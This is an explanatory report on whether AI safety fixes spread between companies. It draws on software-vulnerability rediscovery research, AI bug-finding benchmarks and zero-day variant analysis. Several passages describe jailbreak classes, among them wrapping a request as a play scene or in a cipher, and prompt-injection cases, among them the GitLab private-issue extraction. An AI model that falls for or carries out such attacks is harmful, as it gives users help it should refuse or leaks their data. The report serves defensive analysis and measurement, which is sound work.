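# Do AI safety fixes spread between companies, or is each flaw found again?

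## What does it mean for a safety fix to transfer?

A safety fix for an AI system transfers when it protects a system other than the one that first received it. In an invented example, a company called Alder runs a chatbot on its own model. In March a user discovers that the chatbot will give dangerous instructions if the request is written as a scene from a play, and Alder blocks the trick within a week. In April the same trick works on the chatbot of a rival, Birch, and on Alder's own next model, released that month, so the fix has transferred to neither.

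The two April failures look alike to a user but have different causes. Birch may never have heard of the trick, while Alder knew about it and then lost its protection.

A flaw is any weakness that lets an AI system or a program behave unsafely, with or without an attacker. A fix is any change meant to stop a flaw. A developer is a company that trains an AI model, and a deployer is a company that offers a product built on a model, whether its own or another company's. Alder is both. A bank that uses Alder's model in its help desk is only a deployer, and it depends on Alder for some fixes and on its own engineers for others.

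The play trick is a jailbreak, which is input from a user that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests on one model but may fail on every other model. In a prompt injection, a system reads material such as an email or a web page and follows instructions in it that its user never asked it to follow. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this form indirect and also recognises a direct form, which the user types. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a systematic survey of prompt injection, separates the two by what the attack overrides. A jailbreak overrides the model's safety training, while an injection overrides instructions from an application or its user. Making a translation tool write computer code breaks only the application's rules, so it is an injection and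 not a jailbreak. This affects who can fix each one, because the developer controls the safety training and the deployer usually writes the application's instructions.

Software security already has terms for some of this. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or to break its security policy. A patch is a change to the code that removes it. The CVE Program, an international volunteer effort, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, the CVE ID, so that different companies know they are discussing the same one. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign these IDs may not reject a flaw merely because the technology is AI. Jailbreaks are still hard to classify, because the same rules advise against counting a way around an inherently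 imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, and a filter that catches most harmful requests is arguably such a technique. Many chatbot failures may therefore never get a CVE ID, which makes it hard to count how often they recur.

### Four ways a flaw comes back

Suppose a second user, who hasn't heard of the first, finds the play trick on Alder's chatbot in March, before the fix is out. This is rediscovery, which means that someone independently finds a flaw that another party has already found. It does not mean that a fix has failed. Rediscovery matters mostly because of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected companies privately, gives them time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The agreed period of silence before publication, called the embargo, protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. To measure rediscovery, researchers need dated reports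 from finders who did not share information, including the duplicate reports that a company closes without publicizing. Researchers have produced estimates of rediscovery for ordinary software.

Suppose Alder blocks the play, and a week later somebody succeeds with a film script. The film script is a variant, meaning a new flaw that has the same root cause as an earlier one or gets round its fix. Showing this takes two tests on the repaired product, in which the old attack fails and the new one works, and some account of the cause. Without that account, the film script might be an unrelated flaw. Counting CVE IDs can't establish whether a flaw is a variant, because when a fix leaves some insecurity behind, the CVE Program lets the numbering organisation either issue a new ID or keep using the old one. The same history can therefore appear as one vulnerability or as two.

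Birch's failure is the same flaw in another company's product. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws "transferable" and argue that researchers who find one often tell only one of the affected developers. To show that both products have the flaw, a tester has to run the same attack on each and record the dates. The test doesn't show why they share it. Birch may be renting Alder's model, or it may have trained its own by similar methods. Showing that a fix has spread is harder. Birch's product must have been vulnerable to the attack and later resisted it, and there should be some record that Alder's work was the reason. Otherwise, Birch may have found and fixed the flaw by itself.

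Alder's failure in April is a regression, which means that a fixed flaw came back in a later version of the same product or model. Showing this requires three results from the same test: the attack works on the old model, fails after the fix, and works on the new model. Without the second result, the fix may never have worked.

Testing each version once is not enough, because a model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public catalogue of weakness types, recommends repeating each test case several times, and testing again whenever a new model is introduced or the weights change. If a fix lowers the attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts, under the rules of a given test) from 60% to 1%, a single retest will find no problem 99 times out of 100. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts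 will still succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so some apparent regressions may only reflect more attempts.

Deployers can also undo a developer's safety work by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a narrower task. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared seven public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Six of the seven scored worse at resisting harmful requests, by about 1 to 14 points, and one scored 6 points better. The sample deliberately included models whose makers had set out to weaken refusals, so it doesn't show how a typical fine-tune affects safety. The average scores also can't show which fixes the extra training undid.

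### Where a fix can go

Alder can put a fix in three places. It can train the model further so that the model refuses. It can add a filter, a separate program that checks the messages going in or the answers coming out. Or it can change the ordinary code of the product, for example to limit which files and tools the chatbot can reach. Developers increasingly combine safeguards at several stages, which the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls defence-in-depth. Where Alder puts the fix largely determines whether anyone else can copy it.

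Fixes transfer easily in ordinary code, because a patch changes particular lines and can be applied wherever those lines exist. If a hundred products include the same faulty library, one patch repairs the library and one CVE ID covers all hundred products, though each maker has to install the update. Some AI flaws are handled the same way. GitLab, a platform for software development, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a kind of work ticket. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-3303 and gives the repaired versions for three release lines (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2).

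A company with different code cannot install GitLab's patch, but it can often borrow an idea. In an example from MITRE, an application puts two catalogue numbers from the user into a prompt, and an attacker types extra instructions after one of them. The fix is a check that rejects any input not formatted as a catalogue number before it reaches the model. A programmer could rewrite that check for another product in minutes, whichever model the product uses. But no check of this kind works for a general chatbot or an email assistant, because they have to accept free text.

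A filter also transfers fairly well, at least technically. It works on text, so Birch could put Alder's filter in front of its own model. The filter might block too many legitimate requests from Birch's customers, and Birch would also inherit its gaps. Damianakis and Psounis point out that detectors often cover only plain English, while the model behind them can also read encoded or translated text.

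The comparison with software fails for fixes made by training. Training sets a model's weights, which are often billions of numbers, and no single weight deals with plays. Further training shifts many weights slightly, and the effect of each shift depends on all the other weights. Birch's model had a different starting point and was trained on different data, so adding Alder's changes to its weights would amount to adding noise. If the two models differ in size, the changes would not even correspond to Birch's weights one to one.

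The same limit holds for very small patches. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short block of numbers that goes in front of every input. The block has 50 rows in the main experiments, and each row is as wide as the model's internal representation. For Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, that is about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. The block can't be used in a model with a different width, and even in one with the same width there is no reason to expect it to work, because training fitted its numbers to the original model's representations.

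Even two patches for the same model may not combine. On difficult test prompts, a patch against toxic language cut Llama-2-7B's share of toxic responses from 100% to 43%. When the researchers averaged it with a separate patch against gender bias, the share returned to 100%. Software patches to unrelated parts of a program would not normally interfere like this.

Safe answers did transfer between model families. Arif and colleagues collected safe responses from a model called Aya-23 and used them to train patches for Llama-2 and Llama-3, with comparable safety gains. This method requires only the ability to query the safer model. Similarly, Alder could send Birch the requests that had gone wrong and the answers it wanted instead, and Birch could train on them. Birch would still have to make and test its own fix, but it would not have to rediscover the flaw.

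Weight changes carry over to some extent between models with a common ancestor. Han and Takahashi computed a small safety adjustment once, from Meta's instruction-tuned model, and attached it to eight related models. Averaged over four measures (resistance to harmful requests, resistance to cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability), the eight had scored 4.2 points below Meta's model, and the adjustment recovered about 2.3 of those points. In a second family, built on Qwen3-1.7B, the safety gains came with a larger increase in needless refusals and a larger loss of general ability. They tested reuse only within each family, and note that few studies have examined transfer between different architectures.

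Attacks spread more easily than fixes. A jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone can paste into any chatbot, though it may not work there. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a system it was not made for, which requires no cooperation from any company. A fix transfers when it protects a system other than the one it was first applied to.

### When two flaws count as one

Two attacks can be "the same trick" at three levels. At the strictest level, they use exactly the same text. At the next, they share a template that an attacker can reuse with different requests. At the loosest, they belong to the same general class, meaning they work the same way, such as by placing a request inside a fictional situation.

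The gap between the levels is enormous. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections and, after removing exact duplicates, had 444,498 distinct attack texts. Their scheme for describing how such texts work has 34 techniques in six classes. (The larger number is not a count of flaws. Much of the collection consists of entries to hacking contests, and in two of these only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their aim.)

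Suppose Alder fixed five jailbreaks in March, and a tester retries all five on the April model. The results in this table are invented.

| Jailbreak fixed in March | Exact text works in April | Template works with other requests or wording | Some attack of the same class works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene from a play | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request in code or cipher | No | Yes | Yes |
| False claim of authority | No | Yes | Yes |
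| Appeal to pity | No | No | Yes |
| Demand for a fixed answer format | No | No | No |
| **Recurrence rate** | **1 of 5 (20%)** | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **4 of 5 (80%)** |

All three rates describe the same model on the same day. The rate cannot fall as the level gets looser, because a text that still works is also a working example of its template and its class. Alder could therefore truthfully announce that 80% of its fixes had held, while a critic using a looser level could truthfully reply that 80% of the problems were back.

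Judging a fix at the level of exact text makes it look better than it is. Changing one character makes a new attack, so a filter that blocks a single string would count as a complete success. The class level can be so broad that a match means almost nothing. In Damianakis and Psounis's scheme, an injection that fits no other class still counts as a manipulation of instructions, so a match in that class is very easy to find. The median template in their curated sample also belonged to two classes. Whether a fix counts as transferred also depends on whose classes one uses. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection, sorts jailbreaks into its own seven families. The template level is probably closest to what an engineer means by fixing something, though people can disagree about how much rewording makes a new template.

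Software records have the same ambiguity. GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under the weakness type for prompt injection, which can be counted as 19 flaws or as one kind of mistake made 19 times. MITRE files that weakness type under command injection, a broader class that includes programs without AI. The CVE Program decides when to issue separate IDs by asking whether the flaws can be fixed independently and whether the products share the vulnerable code. If Alder and Birch trained their models separately, they have two flaws by that test, even though the same text defeats both models.

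## How often do separate searchers find the same software flaw?

Software companies have kept dated reports of security flaws for decades, so researchers can count rediscoveries in browsers and phones far more easily than in chatbots. They started counting because people disagreed about whether anyone should look for flaws at all.

### The argument for leaving flaws alone

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that looking for security flaws might be wasted effort, or even harmful. When a well-meaning researcher reports a flaw, the company releases a patch, which shows attackers where the flaw was. Many users install the patch months late, and attackers break into their machines in the meantime. Without the researcher's report, those break-ins would have happened only if someone else had found the same flaw.

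Rescorla turned this into a comparison of costs. Let C_pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow publication. An attacker who finds the flaw first will also exploit it in secret for a while, at an extra cost of C_priv, before it becomes public anyway. If p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers a flaw the researcher has kept quiet about, reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only when

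p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose the public phase costs $10 million and the secret phase $2 million. Reporting the flaw then lowers the expected cost only if p, the chance of rediscovery, exceeds 10/12, or 83%. If the two phases cost the same, p has to exceed 50%. Rescorla expected the secret phase to cost less, because few attackers know about the flaw then and administrators tend to notice heavy use of it.

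To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that searchers find flaws in random order. If they find 50 of a program's 1,000 flaws in a year, each flaw has a 5% chance of being found that year. Nobody can count the undiscovered flaws, so Rescorla checked whether new finds became rarer as programs aged, which would suggest that the supply was running down. He grouped 1,391 flaws from a public database by the year in which programmers had introduced them. Of the four yearly groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The data could not rule out a practically endless supply, in which case p would be close to zero. Rescorla conceded that some flaws are obvious enough for people to find repeatedly, but he treated them as exceptions.

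The calculation also assumes that fixing a flaw reveals it. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if a company can fix the flaw quietly. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often do this, because its users have nothing to install. A quiet fix spares those users most of C_pub, but it also leaves other companies unaware of the flaw.

Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied in 2005 with a count. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 described 288 flaws and credited somebody with reporting 182 of them. Where a bulletin named several people, Ozment read their own announcements or emailed them to find out whether they had worked together. For 14 flaws, two or three people had reported independently, which is 7.7% of the credited flaws. (Dividing by all 288 would give 4.9%, but Microsoft presumably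 found many of the uncredited ones itself.)

Ozment thought this was an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited every later reporter and people had little reason to report a flaw again once a patch was out. In one case the second report came nine days after the first. In another it came more than two years later, and Microsoft recorded it only because the patch had taken 758 days.

Ozment also gave reasons to doubt the assumption of random order. Searchers often use the same tools, and when somebody describes a new kind of mistake, others look for it in the same popular products. Searchers can also converge on a new target. Between August and October 2004, they published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the shared code that programs use to process image files. If searchers converge like this, p is high for some flaws and close to zero for others, so an average over all flaws describes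 neither group well.

### Counting duplicate reports

For a larger count, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, turned to the records of four products. They took the number of flaws that at least two separate parties had reported and divided it by the number of all flaws in the sample:

rediscovery rate = flaws with at least one independent duplicate report ÷ all recorded flaws

A flaw with duplicates counts once, whether it has one duplicate or eleven, the highest number in the data. The data include only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which they also include medium-severity flaws.

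| Software | Period | Flaws in the sample | Flaws with an independent duplicate | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | July 2015–November 2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| **All four** | **2009–2017** | **2,679** | **340** | **12.7%** |

These figures are from the revised version of October 2017. In the July version, the researchers had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug tracker. Some of those duplicates were one person reporting the same bug twice, and others were repeat reports from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for feeding junk data to Chrome until it crashes. Removing such cases and adding newly accessible records lowered the rates for both Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The researchers still counted a flaw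 if ClusterFuzz and an outsider had each found it, since those are separate parties.

Records can also omit rediscoveries. Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, was in the code for years before a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so this rediscovery is not among the two in the table. Duplicates may also be more common among less serious flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs paying outsiders to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates affected 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers.

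Most of the duplicate reports came quickly. Within a month, somebody else had reported 6.9% of the serious Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android ones. Those shares were 68% of Chrome's level after a year and 64% of Android's final level. By three months, they had risen to 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. These figures help in judging how long an embargo can safely last.

### What happens when the recording stops

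All these counts depend on how long the tracker keeps recording. Once a fix is public, a second finder gains little by reporting the flaw, so its count effectively ends.

This table uses an invented product with 100 flaws, 24 of which a second party would find within a year of the first report. It would find eight in the first month, four in the next two months and twelve after that. The rows differ only in when the company releases its fixes, after which the duplicates stop.

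| Fixes released after | Duplicates recorded | Rediscovery rate | Share of duplicates from the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 8% | 100% |
| 3 months | 12 | 12% | 67% |
| 12 months | 24 | 24% | 33% |

The searchers are equally good in every row, but the measured rate triples from the first row to the last. A company that fixes flaws quickly will therefore seem to have flaws that few others can find. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may patch within seven days, which could help explain OpenSSL's low rate. Early fixes also cut off late duplicates, so rediscovery looks more concentrated in the first month than it really is, as the last column shows. This affects the figures of 64% and 68%.

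A 2023 study by Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, helps to separate the two effects. They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. They included flaws of every severity and distinguished the stable versions that ordinary people use from the development versions that mostly attract testers.

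| | Share of flaws rediscovered | Average time to a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 12 days |
| Chromium, stable | 8.63% | 81 days |
| Firefox, stable | 9.27% | 74 days |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 103 days |

The rediscovery rate was lowest where patching was fastest and highest where it was slowest, as expected from the invented example. Four pairs of numbers are too few to prove a connection, and the number of searchers also differed. In Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable versions, compared with 198 in development versions.

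Atefi and colleagues then removed much of the effect of patching by measuring, for each day or week, the share of still-unfixed flaws that somebody rediscovered. In stable Chromium, their fitted curve starts at about 2% in the first week and falls to less than half of that by the fourth. Patching alone therefore doesn't explain why rediscoveries cluster early. The researchers concluded that products contain a limited pool of flaws that are quick to find, while other flaws may stay hidden for a long time. This supports Ozment's case against the assumption that flaws are found in random order, as well as Rescorla's suspicion that most of the remaining flaws are hard to rediscover.

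However, Rescorla's p concerns attackers, while these trackers mostly record reports from people who want to help, and the two groups may look for different things. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable versions, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, which rarely appeared in outsiders' reports. The samples are small, but they suggest that a duplicate rate among bug hunters may not reliably predict what attackers will find.

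### Flaws that somebody keeps secret

If the finder of a flaw never reports it, no patch cuts short the time in which others might find it too. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research organisation RAND, analysed 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. A private group had collected them between 2002 and 2016, and Ablon and Bogart thought the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold. They checked how many of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public.

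Outsiders exposed about 40% of the collection over the whole 14 years. But the owner of such a collection would regularly throw out exploits whose flaws had become public, so Ablon and Bogart also divided the period into shorter intervals and removed those exploits at the end of each one. Outsiders exposed 5.76% of the collection in the median year and 0.87% in the median 90-day interval. The 90-day figure is far below the three-month rates for Chrome and Android.

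Herr and colleagues disputed that rediscovery rates are generally as low as RAND found, and attributed most of the gap between the studies to different data and a different question. Specialists who build exploits choose flaws that give useful access to a target, and may know how to find ones that few others can. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla cover a wider range. RAND also counted only rediscoveries that became public, so if a foreign intelligence service found one of the flaws and kept it secret, RAND would not have counted it as rediscovered.

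The choice of calculation probably explains part of the gap as well. In a separate analysis, Ablon and Bogart estimated how long an exploit survives before its flaw becomes public, using the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and a clear status. The average was 6.9 years, and a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. Their model assumes that the risk of exposure stays constant over time, so an average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly risk of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%, more than twice their headline rate of about 6%. The headline rate is a median across years, and its calculation also included exploits whose status was unknown or that later code changes had disabled. A reader could therefore take either figure from the report as the chance that outsiders will expose a secret flaw within a year.

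Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the collection remains closed. Risk Based Security, a vulnerability-data company whose article is now on Flashpoint's website, made this its main objection and assembled an open set of Microsoft credits to show how much the choice of data affects the result. In that set, nine researchers had reported the same flaw. Microsoft had also credited one person twice for a single flaw, through two companies that buy such reports, which a careless count would treat as a rediscovery.

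The evidence contradicts a rediscovery probability, p, close to zero in Rescorla's inequality. But if p were 12.7%, reporting would still be worthwhile only if secret exploitation did about 6.9 times as much damage as the break-ins after publication. At Android's 21.9%, it would have to do about 3.6 times as much. The true p over a flaw's whole life is probably higher than either figure, since both counts largely end at the patch, but it may be lower for attackers alone. Ozment and his successors therefore showed that rediscovery is common enough to matter, but not that it is common enough to justify reporting under Rescorla's inequality. Installing patches faster would strengthen the case for reporting more directly, because it would reduce C_pub.

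### AI tools join the search

By April 2026, the security mailing list for Linux's kernel (the core of the operating system) was receiving duplicate reports every day, which "never happened before", according to a statement by the developer Willy Tarreau republished in Willison (2026). Tarreau wrote that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year the number rose to perhaps ten a week, and the increase was low-quality AI output. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a day, and most were now correct.

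Other maintainers soon described the same thing. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, the senior Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. He was replying to Clemens Lang of the Linux distributor Red Hat, who had seen several groups using AI models report the same issue during an embargo. Three weeks later Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once, while the invalid reports had so far all been different.

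More reports would explain some of this even if each flaw were no easier to find than before. At two or three reports a week, a duplicate rate of 5% produces about one duplicate every two months. At five to ten reports a day, the same rate produces two or three a week. At that volume, one duplicate a day on the kernel list would take a rate of only 10% to 20%, which would not have been unusual for Chrome or Android a decade ago. The number of searchers matters too, because any two of them can find the same flaw. Ten searchers form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the searchers roughly quadruples the opportunities for a duplicate.

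The speed of duplication is harder to explain by volume alone. In Herr and colleagues' data, 6.9% of serious Chrome flaws had a duplicate after a month, whereas the kernel duplicates arrive within days. People who give similar instructions to similar models may well get similar answers, which is a stronger form of Ozment's point about shared tools. But none of the maintainers published a count, and Bagnall calls the figure of one third a rough estimate.

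One participant in the discussion was tempted to treat every flaw found with AI as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Another went further and said people should consider them already public. Bagnall countered that AI models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack, so it has become more important that everyone who ships the affected software releases the fix at the same time. That is a reason to keep coordinating, though perhaps over days rather than months.

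### Testing whether one model finds what another found

Laboratory tests can control who searches and where. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, inexpensive models could find known flaws again. The 95 publicly disclosed flaws came from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, whose own system had discovered them in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL. Each model received a vulnerable version of the code but no description of the flaw. A larger model judged each report without knowing which of the ten had written it. A report counted only if it identified the same piece of code, underlying mistake, condition for an attack and harm as the original flaw.

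The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) over four passes, and the weakest found 38. On average, a single pass found only about two thirds of the flaws the same model found in four. One pass from each of the four leading models would together be expected to find 68 flaws, slightly more than four passes from the best model.

The test made rediscovery easier in two ways. The researchers told each model which files to examine, usually one to seven files with a median of 911 lines in total, while a real searcher would have to choose among all the files in a project. Every flaw in the set was also one that an AI system had already found, so flaws that such systems can't find could not lower the score. The 68% shows that once somebody knows roughly where to look, finding the flaw again often doesn't require an advanced model. It does not measure how likely a stranger with a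 cheap model is to find a given flaw.

The models also tended to find and miss the same flaws. In the runs where a model first wrote itself a short briefing on the code, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws and missed the same 11. If each model had found as many flaws as it did, but at random, the expected number found by all ten would be less than one, and so would the expected number missed by all ten. Some flaws are much easier to find than others. Of the 21 that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, the languages of many web applications. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, the language of a lot of older and lower-level software.

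This is the reverse of Rescorla's random order. A company that runs an AI scanner over its web application and repairs what it finds is probably removing many of the flaws that the next scanner would find. The hard-to-find flaws in C may survive several scanners, and another scan with a similar model will not necessarily expose them. AISLE's own system had already found those 11, so models of this kind tend to miss the same flaws as each other, though a different searcher may find them.

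A smaller experiment gave a much lower result. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and described flaws the model had found. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether three other models could find six of these flaws, which were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and the video software FFmpeg. Each model received the relevant file or files and had three attempts at each flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts (11%) identified the intended flaw.

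GPT-5.5 made five of the six matches, finding a FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and an FFmpeg flaw in two. A Claude model found the FreeBSD flaw once. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, proposed more candidates than either other model but found nothing on the list. The FreeBSD flaw was the most direct of the six flaws, since the program copied data into a fixed space without checking the length. To find the four flaws that no model matched in the assigned task, a model had to keep track of less obvious conditions, such as a counter that could grow until it equalled a value reserved for "empty". Typically a model settled early on another plausible mistake in the same file and stopped there.

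In their comparison of models, David and Gervais label the Claude model "Opus 4.7", but the identifier they list, claude-opus-4-20250514, contains a date in May 2025. The identifier for Kimi K2 also points to a 2025 version. The result therefore provides little evidence of what the strongest models could do by late 2026.

The gap between 68% and 11% has several likely causes. The 68% is AISLE's result for the best of ten models, with four passes combined, while the 11% is an average of single attempts by three models, two of them old. All six Mythos flaws were in the kind of low-level code where AISLE's models also did worse, with a median of 31% for flaws in C and 81% for flaws in JavaScript. The files were longer too, at up to 4,461 lines. Anthropic had picked the Mythos flaws to show what its model could do, so they were probably harder than average.

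### Why the figures do not form a trend

These figures count different things, so they may not show that rediscovery has become more common, even though some of them rise over time, from 7.7% in the early 2000s to 12.7% in the 2010s and about a third in 2026.

| Source | What the figure covers | What counts as finding it again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 credited Microsoft flaws | An independent report, normally before the patch | 7.7% |
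| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four products | A report by a different party, normally before the patch | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 exploits held in secret | Public exposure by an outsider | 5.76% in the median year |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium and Firefox flaws of all severities | A report by a different bug hunter | 4.3% to 12.4% |
| Bagnall | Valid security bugs in Samba | More than one report | "Maybe a third" |
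| Simecek and colleagues | 95 flaws already found by AI | A match by the best model in four passes | 68% |
| David and Gervais | 54 attempts at six flaws | A match in a single attempt | 11% |

Estimates of how often flaws in Chrome are rediscovered depend heavily on what is counted. Herr and colleagues cite a 2013 study that put the rate at 4.6%, but their own figure, for serious flaws in stable versions, was 10.8%. Atefi and colleagues later found a rate of 8.63% for flaws of all severities in stable versions. The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, even though the periods overlap. Counting reports instead of flaws gives a still higher figure, because one flaw can attract many duplicates. Chromium's tracker held 3,905 duplicate reports and 21,453 originals, or about 18 duplicates for every 100 originals.

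The laboratory results are not directly comparable with bug-tracker records. People who report flaws to a bug tracker can look anywhere, and many of them never looked near the flaw in question. In the laboratory, every model received the right file and had to search it. A model could therefore score 68% in AISLE's test and still find very few of the same flaws in a real project, if it spent its time on other files.

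These figures also don't measure whether two companies' products share a flaw, so a high rediscovery rate at one company is not evidence about the other. Two people who report the same Chrome flaw have examined the same code, and one patch fixes it. When the same trick works on two separately trained chatbots, each company needs its own fix.

Measuring a trend requires data from one tracker, under one set of rules, over many years. Atefi and colleagues come closest to this, reporting that Chromium's share of duplicate reports stayed fairly stable from year to year, at around 18% with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Their data end in September 2022, before the surge that the kernel maintainers describe. Repeating the count on Chromium's tracker for 2026, and adjusting for how quickly Google now releases fixes, would show whether AI tools have made each flaw more likely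 to be found twice or have mainly increased the number of reports.

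## How often do patched software flaws return?

When several people report the same flaw, one working patch resolves all their reports. But some patches block only the reported attack and leave the underlying mistake in place. Others work for years until a programmer unknowingly removes them.

Much of the evidence comes from zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. Finding one should be hard, but it takes much less work if a company has only partly fixed an old flaw.

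### How defenders look for variants

Variant analysis is the search for flaws similar to one just reported. Internet Explorer shows what can happen without it. Between December 2018 and January 2020, attackers exploited four closely related flaws in JScript, the browser's old engine for running code from web pages. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, by Maddie Stone, then at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, traces how they were connected. JScript has a routine that frees memory the program no longer needs. In all four cases the routine missed a variable, so the program went on using memory it had already freed.

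Microsoft's September 2019 patch for the second flaw did not stop the attack that had prompted it. Another patch in November fixed this and closed a variant, but by January attackers were using a different variant. Google attributed all four attacks to the same group, which reused its method each time.

Defenders doing variant analysis begin with the root cause, which is the mistake in the code rather than the particular route the attacker took to it. In JScript, the clean-up routine failed to keep track of some variables. Defenders then search the rest of the code for the same pattern, in this case for other variables the routine might miss. They can do this by reading the code or by adjusting the automated tools that failed to find the first flaw. They then fix every instance, including those that nobody has reported. Finally, they add a regression test, a small program that tries to trigger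 the flaw, and run it on each later version.

Stone calls a patch correct if it completely stops exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if it covers every place that needs it. The September patch was not correct, and the November patch was not comprehensive. In a review of early 2022, Stone (2022) also advises companies to show a planned patch to whoever reported the flaw, since that person may see how to bypass it.

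Users remain exposed while this work is done, so a company may reasonably release a narrow patch first. But a narrow patch carries the risk Rescorla saw in any patch, and it also leaves part of the flaw open to attackers.

Variant analysis means searching for other places with the same mistake, and it requires code that people or tools can read. A company can do this with a chatbot's ordinary code but not with the model's weights. It has to try variants on the running model instead, and it can't know how many it has missed.

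### How many exploited flaws were variants

Stone compared each detected and disclosed zero-day with earlier flaws. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) extended the count to all of 2022.

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The full-year figure includes the half-year one, so the table covers only two separate years. Google thought the rise since 2020 probably had a combination of causes. Companies may be fixing flaws less thoroughly, attackers may be using more variants, and defenders may have become better at detecting and recognising variants.

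Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 were related to zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021, so the companies knew that attackers were interested in that part of their code. Google's count of variants also includes two regressions, one in Safari and one in Windows.

Deciding what counts as a variant takes judgement. In June 2022, Stone listed one flaw in a phone's graphics driver as the counterpart of a bug elsewhere in Linux. A year later, Google listed it as a variant of an earlier zero-day in the same driver. Stone also doubted that attackers had exploited one of the six variants from 2020, a flaw in Firefox, but kept it because Mozilla had marked it as exploited. With 24 flaws in the sample, reclassifying one changes the share of variants by about four percentage points.

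Google's later reviews don't continue the series. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported 97 zero-days for 2023, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reported 90 for 2025, but neither counted variants.

*We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024), the full version of the 2023 review, also raised the total for 2022 from 41 flaws to 62, after Google merged its records with those of Mandiant, a security company it owns. Assuming the 62 include the original 41, the share of variants in 2022 was between 27% (if none of the added flaws was a variant) and 61% (if all of them were).

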